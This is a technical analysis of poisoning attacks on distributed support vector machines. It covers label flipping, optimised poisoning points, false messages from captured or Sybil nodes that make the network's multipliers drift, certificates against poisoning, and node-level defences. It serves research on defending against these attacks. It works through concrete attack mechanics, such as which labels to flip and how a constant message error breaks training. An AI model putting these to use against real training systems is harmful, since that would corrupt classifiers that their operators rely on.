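Many of the altered readings in these experiments could lie far outside any plausible range. An attacker who flips only the labels avoids this risk. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that flipped labels introduce no odd-looking data that might alert the victim. In a plant, the labels may come from inspection records, so access to the maintenance log could be enough to flip them. Zhang and Zhu modelled such an attacker in *A game-theoretic analysis of label flipping attacks on distributed support vector machines* (2017) and published the model again in 2020, alongside the game with altered readings.

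### Two copies of each sample

At each attacked node, Zhang and Zhu list every sample twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite one. An indicator vector $\theta_v$ with $2N_v$ entries, each 0 or 1, picks one copy of each sample. Let $\tau_{vn}=\theta_{v(n+N_v)}$ be the entry for the copy with the opposite label, so that $\tau_{vn}=1$ means a flip, and let $s_{vn}=w_v^Tx_{vn}+b_v$ be the score. The objective is then

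$$K=\tfrac12\sum_v\|w_v\|^2+VC_l\sum_v\sum_n\Big((1-\tau_{vn})[\,1-y_{vn}s_{vn}\,]_+ +\tau_{vn}[\,1+y_{vn}s_{vn}\,]_+\Big)-V_aC_a\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_a}\sum_n\tau_{vn}.$$

The learner minimises $K$ subject to the consensus constraints, and the attacker maximises it. Each flip carries a penalty of $V_aC_a$ for the attacker. The attacker also has a budget $Q$ at each node, which in the experiments is the largest number of labels it may flip there. At honest nodes, every $\tau_{vn}$ is zero.

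In training, a flip changes only the upper bounds on the unknowns $\lambda$, which measure how strongly each sample influences the classifier. Each copy's bound is $VC_l$ times its entry in $\theta_v$. After a flip, the true copy's bound is zero, so it has no influence, while the false copy can have as much influence as any genuine sample.

### Whole flips and fractions of a flip

Zhang and Zhu cite the minimax theorem to argue that it does not matter whether the learner or the attacker chooses first. The theorem requires that the attacker can also use any mixture of two permitted choices. Label flips don't meet this condition because a label is either flipped or not, and an example with two samples shows that the order then matters.

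Suppose one node holds a healthy sample at $x=-1$ and a faulty one at $x=1$, with $C_l=1$, $Q=1$ and no cost for the attacker. If the learner chooses first, it does best with $w=0$ and $b=0$, which gives an objective of 2. Any other classifier either fits the true labels worse or lets the attacker gain by flipping a label. If the attacker chooses first and flips nothing, the learner picks $w=1$ and $b=0$, and the objective is 0.5. If the attacker flips one label, both samples have the same label and the learner reaches an objective of zero. The attacker therefore does best by flipping nothing, so the objective is 0.5 when the attacker chooses first, compared with 2 when the learner does.

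If the attacker flips half of each label, each sample counts half with its true label and half with the opposite one. The objective is then at least 2 for every classifier, and both orders give 2. The two orders agree in general because $K$ is convex in the classifier and linear in the flips. Zhang and Zhu's algorithm allows fractional flips, so the theorem holds for the game they actually solve.

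If a fraction stands for the probability that the attacker flips a label, the saddle point with fractions describes a learner who must choose a classifier before the attacker flips any labels. A node instead trains on the labels it has after the attack, so the saddle point can greatly overstate the training loss under real flips.

### One attacker step on four samples

The attacker's problem is easy to solve for a fixed classifier. The attacker calculates how much each flip would raise the hinge loss, multiplies this by $VC_l$, subtracts the cost $C_a$, and flips the labels with the largest positive net gains until it reaches the budget $Q$. The table shows this step for the four vibration readings at a single node with $C_l=0.1$, where ordinary training gave $w=0.4$ and $b=-1$, using $C_a=0.01$ and $Q=2$.

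| Reading | True label | Score | Loss, true label | Loss, flipped label | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | healthy | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | healthy | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 2 | faulty | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| 5 | faulty | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.19 |

The attacker flips the labels of the readings 0 and 5, but not the label of 2, because the classifier already gets that reading wrong. If the node now retrains completely, it finds $w=-0.4$ and $b=1$, the reverse of its previous classifier, and gets three of the four readings wrong instead of one. In the next step, the attacker restores both labels and flips the label of the reading 2. As in the game with altered readings, the attacker and the node may not reach the saddle point by taking turns.

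If the attacker can flip fractions of labels, the saddle point of this example is at $w=0.02$ and $b=-0.05$, where the attacker flips 58% of the label for 0 and 58% of the label for 5. Both parameters are one twentieth of their original values. The boundary is still at 2.5, so the classifier gives every reading the same label as before, even though the attack has raised the training objective from 0.24 to 0.40.

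### Results for label flipping

Zhang and Zhu first tested the attack on a fully linked network of six nodes, each with 40 training and 500 test samples. The two classes were Gaussian distributions centred at $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. They overlap so much that even the best classifier has a risk of 24%.

With $C_a=0.01$, the attacker could flip 30 labels at each of four nodes, 30 at a single node, or 10 at each of four nodes, for a total of 120, 30 or 40 of the 240 labels. The risk was higher with four attacked nodes than with one, and higher with 30 flips per node than with 10. It also rose at the honest nodes.

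Raising $C_a$ to 5, with 30 flips allowed at each of four nodes, removed the effect. Each flip then carries a penalty of 20, while the losses are multiplied by 6, so a flip benefits the attacker only if it raises the hinge loss by more than $10/3$. Only correctly classified samples with a score above $7/3$ in absolute value meet this condition. The learner can eliminate the attacker's gain from most of these flips by reducing its weights slightly.

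The next table shows the average risk in percent for the Spambase e-mails. Every network has 240 training samples in total.

| Network | Neighbours per node | No attack | Flipped labels | Altered readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six nodes | 2 | 11.6 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
| 2: six nodes | 5 | 10.6 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
| 3: six nodes, best-connected attacked | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 11.7 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| 3: six nodes, least-connected attacked | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 11.7 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
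| 4: twelve nodes | 2 | 13.5 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

In Networks 1, 2 and 4, the attacker controlled every node and could flip half of the labels. In Network 3, it could flip half of the labels at three nodes or alter the readings at two. Altering readings did more damage throughout, but the two attacks did not have comparable budgets. The budget for altering readings was $10^{10}$ per node, enough to move a single e-mail's measurements by 100,000 units. In Network 4 it was half that, enough to move them by about 71,000 units.

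Zhang and Zhu again conclude that networks with fewer nodes and more links are safer. But the networks already differed in risk before the attack. Flipping labels raised the risk by 20.7 percentage points in Network 1, 18.8 in Network 2 and 21.5 in Network 4. For a given set of flipped labels, all connected networks have the same exact solution, as they do for altered readings.

A much simpler attack would have done more harm. About 39% of the e-mails in Spambase are spam, or roughly 16 out of 40, so an attacker who may flip 20 labels at each node could usually relabel all the spam as legitimate. The trained classifier would then let every e-mail through, and its risk would be about 39%, compared with the 32.3% and 29.4% in the table. The attacker in the game would never choose this attack, because leaving only one label in the learner's data reduces its training loss to zero.

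### Training loss as the wrong target

The extreme case is an attacker who flips every label at every node. For each sample,

$$[\,1-(-y)(-w^Tx-b)\,]_+=[\,1-y(w^Tx+b)\,]_+ ,$$

so the reversed classifier $(-w,-b)$ has the same loss on the flipped labels as $(w,b)$ has on the true ones. The length of $w$ does not change either. Training therefore ends with the same objective as before and with a classifier that reverses every label. A risk of 8% becomes 92%. Measured by the learner's training loss after retraining, this attack achieves nothing, and if flips cost anything, the attacker would have done better to stay idle.

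Like the game with altered readings, this one rewards the attacker for increasing the training loss rather than the number of errors. This reward makes sense when the classifier is fixed and its labels are true. After an attack, however, the training loss measures how well the classifier fits false labels, and the attacker may want it to fit them well.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, had already given the attacker a more suitable goal. Their attacker adds a point $x_c$ with a label of its choice to the training data of an ordinary SVM. It then measures the damage on a separate set of clean validation samples:

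$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_k[\,1-y_kf_{x_c}(x_k)\,]_+ ,$$

where $f_{x_c}$ is the score function that the SVM learns from the training data including $x_c$. The problem has two levels, because evaluating any attack means solving the learner's training problem first. With clean validation data, an attack that reverses the classifier scores very highly.

This goal makes the attacker's problem much harder because the objective is not convex and may have many local maxima. Biggio and colleagues move the attack point in small steps in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and update the SVM after every step. Their formula for this direction is valid only while no sample becomes a support vector or stops being one, so the steps must be small. For a linear SVM, the loss can grow without limit as the point moves away, so they also restrict how far it may go.

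The attack was still effective. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, adding a single attack image to the training set raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for that image started from a real image with the wrong label and ended with a blurred mixture of the two digits. The final image did considerably more damage than the mislabeled original.

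*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to label flips. The attacker may flip up to $L$ labels and wants the retrained SVM to do badly on the true labels. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For 20 flips among 200 samples there are about $10^{27}$ possible sets, and checking each one would require training an SVM.

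Xiao and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. One of them also lists each sample with both labels, but selects labels that the new classifier will fit well and the original one fits badly. Flipping every label scores very well by that measure. In their tests with curved boundaries, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

They also tried flipping the labels of the samples farthest from the boundary. This is nearly the same as the attacker's step in Zhang and Zhu's game, where the attacker gains more from flipping a correctly classified sample the farther it is from the boundary. Methods that tried to increase the error on the true labels generally did more damage. The simulated risks from Zhang and Zhu's game are therefore not upper limits on the damage an attacker could do with the same number of flips.

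In a distributed SVM, a two-level attack also requires more knowledge, because the attacker needs the data of all the nodes, or a substitute, to predict how the network will retrain. Biggio and colleagues suggest using a substitute data set drawn from the same distribution. An intruder at one node could use that node's records if the other nodes observe similar things.

### Certificates for a trained SVM

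Unlike simulated attacks, a certificate can rule out a worse attack. A certificate against label flipping is a proof that the classifier would give a particular input the same label after any $r$ or fewer flips in the training data. It is exact if $r$ is the largest number for which this is true. The proof is useful even if the attacker has already flipped labels. If there were at most $r$ flips, the true labels are within $r$ flips of the recorded ones, so training on the true labels would have given that input the same label.

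*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) turns the two-level problem for an SVM into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The result is exact, but the method is practical only for a few hundred training samples, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026). Zhang and Zhu's test networks are about that size, with 180 to 240 samples.

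Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a case that is much easier to solve. Their SVM has no separate intercept. It measures the similarity of two samples with a kernel $k$, which for a linear classifier is the product of their measurement vectors. If the constant $C$ that weights the losses satisfies

$$\max_i\sum_j|k(x_i,x_j)|\le\frac1C ,$$

then every sample has the maximum influence $C$, whatever the labels are. The label of a new input $x$ is simply the sign of $\sum_iy_ik(x_i,x)$. Each training sample casts a vote for its own label with a weight given by the kernel. To find the smallest successful attack, it is enough to flip the votes that contribute most to the current result, one after another, until the sign changes.

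In the example of the four vibration readings, we can subtract 2 from each reading and add a second measurement, always 1, to stand in for the intercept, so that $k(x,x')=xx'+1$. The condition then requires $C\le1/18$. For a new reading of 0, the four samples contribute 5, 3, −1 and 5 towards the label "healthy", 12 in total. Flipping the label of a sample that contributes 5, the largest contribution, lowers the total by 10 to 2, so no single flip changes the answer. For a new reading of 5, the samples contribute 5, 2, 1 and 10 towards "faulty". Flipping the last label lowers the total from 18 to −2, which changes the answer.

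On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method certified none beyond 500. They used a kernel that makes the SVM equivalent to an extremely wide neural network, but the certificate involves no approximation for the SVM itself. The certificate requires a very small $C$, which can make the classifier less accurate on clean data. Zhang and Zhu's experiments used $C_l=1$ and up to 240 samples, which is far outside the permitted range.

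Other certificates cover more kinds of poisoning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general framework that is sound, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable model, and complete, meaning it can certify every robust one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to change one prediction, such as the decision on the attacker's own loan application. It proves that finding a linear classifier's robustness to such attacks is NP-complete. A fast exact method for all cases is therefore unlikely, and the paper offers approximations instead.

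### Guarantees for a network

None of these certificates was designed for distributed training, but some can carry over. Nodes that train to convergence hold the pooled SVM, so a certificate for the pooled SVM is also valid for them, provided that every node follows the procedure and solves the same version of the problem. Calculating an exact certificate with integer programming would require collecting all the data in one place, which distributed training is meant to avoid. When $C$ is small, the nodes would only need to share their samples' largest contributions to each prediction. But doing this for many inputs would gradually reveal the samples.

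The number of flips is a more serious obstacle. Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some predictions on CIFAR-10 against flips of 2% of the labels, but an attacker who controls one of six equally large nodes can flip 17%.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* gives the closest result for networks. It analyses nodes that take gradient steps and average their models. If a share $\delta$ of the nodes has poisoned labels, the average squared gradient of the honest nodes' objective ends up at most of order $\delta^2A^2$, where $A$ limits how far the poisoned gradients can stray. Poisoning four nodes in ten instead of one therefore makes this part of the bound 16 times as large. The proof requires gradients that change smoothly, so it excludes the hinge loss, which has a kink, but it could cover the smoothed versions used in recent training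 methods. The bound on the gradient also does not limit the risk.

A different design would give a guarantee against attacks on whole nodes. In the older certificates that Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on, separate classifiers are trained on separate parts of the data and then vote. If each node trained a classifier on only its own samples, an attacker could change only one vote per attacked node, however many labels it flipped there. When six nodes agree on a label, attacking the data of two of them cannot change the outcome. The nodes could exchange their trained classifiers once and count the votes locally.

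But such nodes would not learn from one another during training, so a node with data only from healthy motors would always vote "healthy". In Forero and colleagues' test on diabetes data, nodes that trained alone did much worse than the pooled SVM, and voting would probably make up only part of the difference.

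## False messages between nodes

An attacker who sends false messages between nodes can impose any classifier on the whole network or keep the training from ever settling. Changing readings or labels gives an attacker less power, because the network still has an ordinary training problem with a solution, and the bound $VC_l$ limits the influence of each altered sample.

In the simplest attack, a captured node sends the same parameters $c$ in every round. As long as a neighbour's parameters differ from $c$, the neighbour's multiplier keeps growing and pushes them towards $c$. The training converges because the captured node acts exactly like an honest node whose local problem allows only the solution $c$. Every node then ends up with the attacker's classifier, however much data the honest nodes hold. In the example with two nodes and one sample each, if node B always sends $w=-1$ and $b=0$,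 node A adopts this classifier and mislabels its only sample.

Munsing and Moura (2018), in *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization*, distinguish changes to a node's local problem from errors that vary from round to round. A changed local problem still has a solution, and other nodes can hardly tell it from an honest node's problem with unusual data. Varying errors can prevent convergence.

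### How a small error accumulates

In Zhang and Zhu's simulated Sybil attack, the false neighbour returns the victim's own parameters with a small error. Suppose that the error is always the same vector $e$, so that node $v$ sends $r_v$ and receives $r_v+e$. This neighbour then changes the node's multiplier in every round by

$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(r_v-(r_v+e)\big)=-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,e .$$

The difference stays the same because the reply moves along with the node, whereas with an honest neighbour it would shrink as the two nodes approached each other.

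In the sum of the multipliers, the updates between honest nodes cancel, but the false neighbour's contribution has no counterpart at any honest node. After $t$ rounds, therefore,

$$\sum_{v\ \text{honest}}\alpha_v=-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,t\,e .$$

If the training is to come to rest, the data have to balance this sum. Setting the derivative of each node's objective with respect to the intercept to zero and adding up the honest nodes gives

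$$\sum_v\sum_n\lambda_{vn}y_{vn}=2\sum_v\alpha_{v,b}\approx-\eta\,t\,e_b ,$$

where the index $b$ marks the intercept entry. The approximation omits the direct pull of the latest reply, which does not accumulate. Let $N_-$ be the number of honest samples with the label $-1$. Since $0\le\lambda_{vn}\le VC_l$, the left side cannot fall below $-VC_lN_-$. For a positive error $e_b$, the data can no longer balance the push $\eta te_b$ after about

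$$t^*=\frac{VC_lN_-}{\eta\,e_b}$$

rounds. From then on, there is no resting point. The intercept rises without limit, and the nodes eventually give every reading the label $+1$. A negative error has the opposite effect, with the number of positive samples in place of $N_-$. The penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ can balance a push on the weights, but only by letting the weights grow.

Suppose a Sybil node attaches to node A in the two-node example and returns A's parameters with 0.01 added to the intercept. With $\eta=1$ and $VC_l=2$, the push grows by 0.01 per round, and the one healthy sample can resist a push of at most 2. The table shows approximate values and omits the initial rounds, in which training settles.

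| Round | Push | $\lambda$ at node A | $\lambda$ at node B | $w$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 235 | 2.35 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |

For 200 rounds, the influence of the two samples changes, but the classifier stays almost exactly the same as the one the nodes would have found without an attack. Once $\lambda$ at node B reaches its upper bound, the intercept starts to rise, and by about round 235 both nodes label node B's healthy sample as faulty. The two nodes' parameters differ by only about 0.005 throughout, so close agreement between honest nodes does not show that training is going well. With many overlapping samples, the boundary would move more gradually, because some samples would reach their upper bounds before others.

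### After the attack stops

When Zhang and Zhu ended an attack on a node's data, the network recovered. It does not fully recover from this kind of false message, because the sum of the honest nodes' multipliers stays where it was when the attack ended. If the Sybil node leaves after round 100, the classifier is still correct, but a second attack would need only half as long to break it. If the Sybil node leaves after round 235, the remaining push of 2.35 exceeds the maximum of 2 that the data can offset, so the intercept continues to rise by about 0.09 per round with no attacker present.

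Even one false message leaves a permanent offset of $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}e$ in the sum. The nodes can remove the offset by resetting all their multipliers to zero at the same time and continuing from their current parameters, since the procedure converges from any starting parameters if the multipliers start at zero. Resetting only some nodes' multipliers would generally create a new imbalance.

### Captured nodes, invented nodes and intercepted links

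In 2020, Zhang and Zhu tested all three network attacks on fully connected networks of four and eight nodes. They added random noise to the parameters, drawing each entry uniformly between 0 and a maximum $R$. $R$ was 1 for captured nodes and 0.01 for Sybil nodes. For intercepted links, where the attacker altered the messages in both directions, $R$ was 0.05 in the smaller network and 0.02 in the larger one.

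The risk rose with the number of compromised nodes or links. Once the attacker compromised more than half of them, the classifier did no better than random labels. Zhang and Zhu conclude that even a little noise in a small part of the network can raise the risk everywhere.

Noise between 0 and $R$ has a mean of $R/2$, so it pushes the parameters in the same direction in every round. In the mechanism above, each false message adds $\eta R/2$ to the push on average. The next table applies this to attacks on exactly half of the nodes or links. Zhang and Zhu do not give the number of samples for this experiment, so the last column assumes 80 samples of each class in the whole network, with $C_l=\eta=1$ as in their experiments. It also assumes that captured nodes alter only what they send and that each Sybil attack adds one false neighbour.

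| Attack | Nodes in network | False messages per round | Mean error | Push per round | Rounds until the data give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured nodes | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 107 |
| Captured nodes | 8 | 28 | 0.5 | 14 | 46 |
| Sybil nodes | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 32,000 |
| Sybil nodes | 8 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 32,000 |
| Intercepted links | 4 | 6 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 2,133 |
| Intercepted links | 8 | 28 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 2,286 |

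The drift of the intercept could easily explain the failures with captured nodes, and those with intercepted links if training ran for a few thousand rounds. It seems too slow to explain the failures under Sybil attacks. But the noise also changes the weights, which can make the classifier fail earlier, depending on the scale of the data. If a measurement is in the hundreds, an error of 0.01 in its weight changes the score by more than 1.

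One half is not a special threshold in this calculation. A single false neighbour is enough if training lasts long enough, and additional ones only shorten the time. The threshold in the experiments probably depends on the size of the noise and the number of rounds, so an honest majority of nodes does not guarantee that a network is safe.

### Noise with a mean of zero

If the errors average to zero, they partly cancel, and the push grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In the two-node example, noise between 0 and 0.01 would overcome the data after about 400 rounds. Noise between −0.005 and 0.005 has the same standard deviation, about 0.0029, but its accumulated push would typically take about 480,000 rounds to reach 2. The Sybil and interception attacks would probably have done much less damage with noise that averages to zero. Captured nodes could still have disrupted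 training directly, because errors of up to 0.5 in every message are large compared with typical weights.

Forero and colleagues list robustness to noisy messages among the advantages of their method. By noise they mean rounding errors, receiver noise and random noise that nodes add to protect privacy. These errors normally average to about zero, whereas an attacker can choose errors that always point the same way. This difference helps to reconcile their claim with the experiments.

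Munsing and Moura tested zero-mean noise on 10,000 random quadratic problems that two parties solved with ADMM. Without noise, the median problem took 63 rounds, and every problem converged within 216. When the attacker randomly raised or lowered each transmitted value by 10%, 86% of the problems had not converged after 500 rounds. Uniform noise centred on zero did not prevent convergence, because small errors were frequent enough for the procedure to finish between larger ones. But they count a run as converged when the remaining disagreement and the latest changes are small. This test can miss an error that accumulates in the nodes' multipliers while the nodes agree closely, as in the two-node example.

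*Noise-Robust and Resource-Efficient ADMM-based Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) removes the multiplier for a network in which clients communicate only with a server. Each client then uses one noisy message from the server per round instead of two, which makes the procedure less sensitive to noise. It would not protect against a constant error, however. If every client received the server's parameters plus $e$, the procedure could converge only when each client's parameters equalled the server's plus $e$. The server's parameters are the average of the clients' parameters, so this is impossible unless $e$ is zero.

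*Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) replaces the strict consensus constraint with a penalty proportional to the distance between neighbours' parameters, on the grounds that the constraint lets Byzantine nodes compromise the system. If the penalty uses absolute differences, a neighbour's influence on each parameter has a fixed upper limit, however long the disagreement lasts. The drawback is that honest nodes may no longer agree exactly.

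### Error bounds and what they assume

Several analyses conclude that unprotected ADMM ends up near the correct solution even if some nodes are faulty. They assume a milder kind of error than the one that causes the drift derived above, so the results don't conflict. In *Robust Decentralized Learning Using ADMM with Unreliable Agents* (Li, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2017), a faulty node adds an error to its parameters, sends the result to all its neighbours and also uses it in its own updates. The error makes each neighbour subtract some amount from its multiplier, and the faulty node adds the same amount to its own, so the multipliers still sum to zero.

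A constant error $e$ at node $i$ then exerts a total push of $2\eta|\mathcal B_i|e$, which does not grow over time. For a captured node with three neighbours, $\eta=1$ and a mean error of 0.5, the push on the intercept is 3. By comparison, a single sample in a four-node network with $C_l=1$ can exert a push of up to 4. The effect of the attack therefore depends greatly on whether the captured node also applies the noise to itself. Zhang and Zhu write that the attacker adds noise to the node's parameters, which could mean that it does or that it does not.

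For convex losses, Li and colleagues bound how far the average training objective over $T$ rounds lies above its minimum. In the notation used here, the bound is

$$\frac{A}{T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\eta\,\kappa\,\|e^{(t)}\|^2+2\sum_v\alpha_v^{(t)T}e_v^{(t)}\Big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2(L_+)}{2\,\sigma_{\min}(L_-)} .$$

The constant $A$ depends on the starting point. The matrices $L_+$ and $L_-$ describe the network. Both have each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, and for every link $L_+$ has a 1 where $L_-$ has a −1. $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The bound shrinks towards zero if the errors stop. Otherwise, it depends on their size and on the multipliers, which contain the accumulated effect of earlier errors. The bound therefore guarantees a limited error only if the multipliers stay limited too.

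Li and colleagues infer that networks with fewer links resist errors better, because $\sigma_{\max}(L_+)$ is smaller. But fewer links also make $\sigma_{\min}(L_-)$ smaller, which raises $\kappa$. For ten nodes, $\kappa$ is about 21 on a ring and 16 in a fully linked network, so the fully linked network has the better constant. In simulations in *Analysis of Distributed ADMM Algorithm for Consensus Optimization* (Majzoobi, Lahouti and Shah-Mansouri, 2019), adding links reduced the final error only slightly.

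For smooth losses with enough curvature, Li and colleagues also prove that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the solution if the squared ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of $L_+$ exceeds a threshold. They report that their ten-node test network meets this condition, but by their own formulas the squared ratio is at most 0.31 in any ten-node network, while the threshold is at least 0.35. The guarantee would not cover a standard SVM in any case, because the hinge loss is not smooth.

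Such errors still did a lot of damage in simulations. Li and colleagues trained an SVM on ten nodes that shared 1,000 samples from two Gaussian classes centred at $(0,0)$ and $(2.8,2.8)$. When three nodes added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the training objective moved far from its minimum and the network learned a clearly wrong boundary. This noise was about 500 times as variable as that of Zhang and Zhu's Sybil nodes.

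Majzoobi and colleagues study independent zero-mean errors and also let each node use its own noisy value. They prove that, for convex losses, the error stays bounded if each round's noise is bounded. In their simulations, a smaller $\eta$ reduced the final error but could slow convergence, so they trained with a large $\eta$ for 200 rounds and then cut it to one hundredth of that value. Because a false neighbour's push per round is $\eta e$, reducing $\eta$ would also slow the drift it causes, but not stop it. They leave noise on the links, where sender and receiver use different values, to future work.

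Vijay, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience*, compared two kinds of error in a ten-node network over 250 rounds. When the faulty nodes added an error that grew by 1 every round, the error of standard ADMM also kept growing. Random errors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 did much less damage. This agrees with the calculation for a constant error, because the faulty nodes in this model also use their own false values. The paper aims to cover Byzantine nodes, but its equations give each node a single error for all its neighbours and do not cover a node that keeps its true parameters and sends false ones.

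### What authentication can prevent

Digital signatures and a list of admitted devices protect against altered messages and invented neighbours. Encryption alone is not enough, because some forms let an intruder change a message they cannot read.

Signatures have to cover the round number as well as the parameters. Otherwise an intruder could record a genuine message and deliver it again in every later round. The neighbour's parameters would then appear never to change, and the multipliers would pull the receiver towards a classifier the neighbour had early in training. An intruder who blocks messages can cause the same problem if the receiver keeps using the last one it got.

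Blocking only one direction of a link is harmful too. If node A receives node B's parameters but B does not receive A's, only A updates its multiplier for that link, and the multipliers no longer sum to zero. Both nodes should therefore skip the update unless each has confirmed that it received the other's message. Confirmations can also get lost, so the nodes may still need to reset their multipliers occasionally.

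A captured node can still sign false parameters with its valid key, and its neighbours cannot repeat the calculation because they do not have its data. Munsing and Moura point out that a node cannot generally tell whether a suspicious message began with its neighbour or with a node further away. An honest neighbour that has received false parameters will run its calculation correctly, get a misleading result and sign it.

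If messages are signed, neighbours can compare them to expose a node that sends them different values in the same round. Munsing and Moura suggest several ways to share the signed messages, including extra links that bypass a suspect neighbour and a blockchain that stores every message. A captured node can avoid exposure by sending every neighbour the same false parameters, and a constant message $c$ is enough to take over the whole network.

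## Checks that each node can run during training

Signatures cannot stop a captured node from sending false parameters or protect against altered readings, but each node can examine its own data and the parameters it receives. Zhang and Zhu proposed four defences in their 2017 paper. One is the choice of network, though their experiments leave its value in doubt. In the other three, a node trains on additional samples, ignores neighbours whose parameters look wrong, or refuses sudden changes to its own parameters. A shorter conference paper, *A game-theoretic defense against data poisoning attacks in distributed support vector machines* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017), presents the last defence, and the journal version, *Game-Theoretic Defense of Adversarial Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2019), covers all four.

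### Adding training samples

Zhang and Zhu tested adding samples to a ring of six nodes that each started with 40. The attacker altered the readings at node 1 with a budget of $10^6$, enough to move one reading by 1,000 units. The learner added 100, 200 or 400 samples to node 1, or 100 or 400 to its honest neighbour, node 2, either at the start or after 50 rounds. Adding more samples lowered the risk further, and they helped more at node 1 than at node 2.

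In the training algorithm, samples at the attacked node can directly oppose the attack term. With the same Gaussian classes as before and $C_l=1$, that term has a length of 1,000, and the 20 samples of one class at node 1 can oppose it with a length of at most about 509. Adding 100 samples, split evenly between the classes, raises this limit to about 1,780, so the node's own data can outweigh the attack.

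In the original game, placing the new samples at an honest node is at least as good as placing them at node 1, which the attacker controls. The pooled SVM is the same either way, but the attacker can alter any samples stored at node 1. Adding samples there therefore allows every attack that was possible before, and some new ones, with the same budget.

To follow the advice, a defender would also have to know which node is compromised. Zhang and Zhu write that the learner may not be able to detect this. Elsewhere they suggest looking for nodes with a high risk, but measuring risk requires correctly labelled samples. A defender who has such samples could replace the suspect records with them, which is better than diluting 40 bad records with 400 good ones. A defender who does not know which node is compromised would have to add 100 samples to every node, or 600 in a six-node network.

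Adding samples protects against an attacker who can alter only a fixed number of records, because the altered records become a smaller share of the data. It takes more memory and computing time, but the messages between nodes stay the same length. Zhang and Zhu recommend the method for networks with fixed links and powerful nodes, such as wired pollution-monitoring stations.

### Comparing parameters with a neighbour's

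In the verification method, each node compares its neighbours' parameters with its own after every exchange. Node $v$ uses the parameters from node $u$ only if

$$\left|\,1-\frac{\|r_u^{(t+1)}\|}{\|r_v^{(t+1)}\|}\,\right|<\tau .$$

If a neighbour $u$ fails the check, the node leaves $u$ out of its multiplier update and out of its local problem in the next round. The node checks every neighbour again each round, so a neighbour that fails once can return later. With a tolerance of $\tau=0.1$, the neighbour's parameter vector must be between 90% and 110% as long as the node's own. With $\tau=0.001$, the lengths must agree to within 0.1%. With $\tau=10$, the neighbour's vector can be any length from zero to 11 times the node's own.

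Zhang and Zhu tested the method on four nodes, one of them under attack, with 60 samples each. With artificial data, a budget of $10^5$ and $\tau=0.1$, the average risk fell. An honest node had almost the same risk as without an attack. The attacked node did worse than it would have without the defence, because it no longer received correct information from the others.

They then compared three tolerances on the Spambase e-mails with a budget of $10^6$. The risk under attack was higher with $\tau=10$ than with $\tau=0.1$, because some misleading parameters still got through. With $\tau=0.001$, the risk under attack was higher than with no defence. Even without an attack, the network did not reach its normal risk at this tolerance, because the nodes rejected useful information.

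These experiments include only one attacked node, and the attacker does not try to stay within the tolerance. The network's layout is also unclear. Zhang and Zhu give its degree as 0.4, but by their own definition a connected network of four nodes has a degree of at least 0.5. The layout matters because, if the nodes form a line, ignoring one in the middle would split the network in two.

### Honest neighbours that differ

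Zhang and Zhu justify the comparison by saying that all nodes should have nearly equal parameters in every round, but the consensus constraints require this only at the end of training. In the two-node example, node A holds a faulty sample at 1 and node B a healthy one at −1, and their intercepts after the first round are 0.6 and −0.6. The test would not detect even this disagreement, because the vectors $(0.4,\,0.6)$ and $(0.4,\,-0.6)$ have the same length.

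The test does react if node A's reading is 3 instead of 1. As calculated earlier, node A then sends $(0.286,\,0.143)$ in the first round, which is 56% shorter than node B's vector. With $\tau=0.1$, each node ignores the other. That would be useful if an attacker had changed the reading from 1 to 3, but a faulty motor that really vibrates at 3 produces the same message. Node B would then lose its only source of information about faulty motors and label every reading as healthy.

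The training formulas also need a correction for a node that ignores all its neighbours. The last diagonal entry of $U_v$ is then zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the node cannot compute its next parameters.

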